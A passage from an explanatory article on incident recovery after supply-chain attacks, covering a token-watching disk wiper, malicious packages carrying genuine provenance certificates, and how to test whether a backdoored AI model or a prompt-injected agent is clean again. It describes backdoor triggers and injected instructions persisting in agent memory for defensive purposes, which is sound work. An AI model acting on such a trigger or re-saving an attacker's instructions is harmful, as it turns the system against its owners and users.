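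The order of the steps matters too. iTnews' *Mini Shai-Hulud worm injects disk wiper into Microsoft Azure PyPI package* describes an earlier attack in the same campaign, in which the malware checked every 60 seconds whether a stolen token still worked. If the owner had cancelled it, the malware deleted the user's home directory. Owners therefore had to disable this check before cancelling the token, even though the attacker could use the token in the meantime.

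A valid provenance record is not enough to identify a clean release. ITPro's *Developers urged to remain vigilant amid continued Miasma malware risks* reports that malicious Red Hat packages carried genuine, accurate certificates of where and how they were built, because the attackers had used Red Hat's own publishing process. The certificates did not show whether anyone at Red Hat had approved the release. An owner who rolls back to the last certified version may therefore restore a malicious one.

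### When is it reasonable to call a system clean?

The best evidence that the attacker's control is gone is a rebuild from parts the attacker could not have changed. The owner should be able to show that the weights, memory, configuration and software each predate the compromise or come from an independent source. New credentials can be trusted only if the owner created them on a clean machine. This evidence depends on knowing when the attack began, so the owner has to check every part again if an investigation later finds that it began earlier.

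The owner can also repeat the original attack on an isolated copy of the rebuilt system. If 300 independent attempts with the known trigger all fail, the owner can be 95% confident that the trigger's success rate is below 1%. For an agent, the test should include the attacker's original page and continue into later sessions, to check that the old instructions are gone and that the agent does not save them again. Neither test covers a second backdoor with a different trigger.

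Many owners of downloaded models have no trusted earlier version and can't afford to retrain. They can report how often a known trigger still works after treatment, but that isn't enough to call the whole model clean. If they keep using the model, they can limit the damage by restricting what it can do, for instance by blocking connections to unknown servers.

A period without incidents is weaker evidence, because an attacker can wait. An owner who required two weeks without incidents after May 19 would have declared Durable Task clean three days before the June attack.
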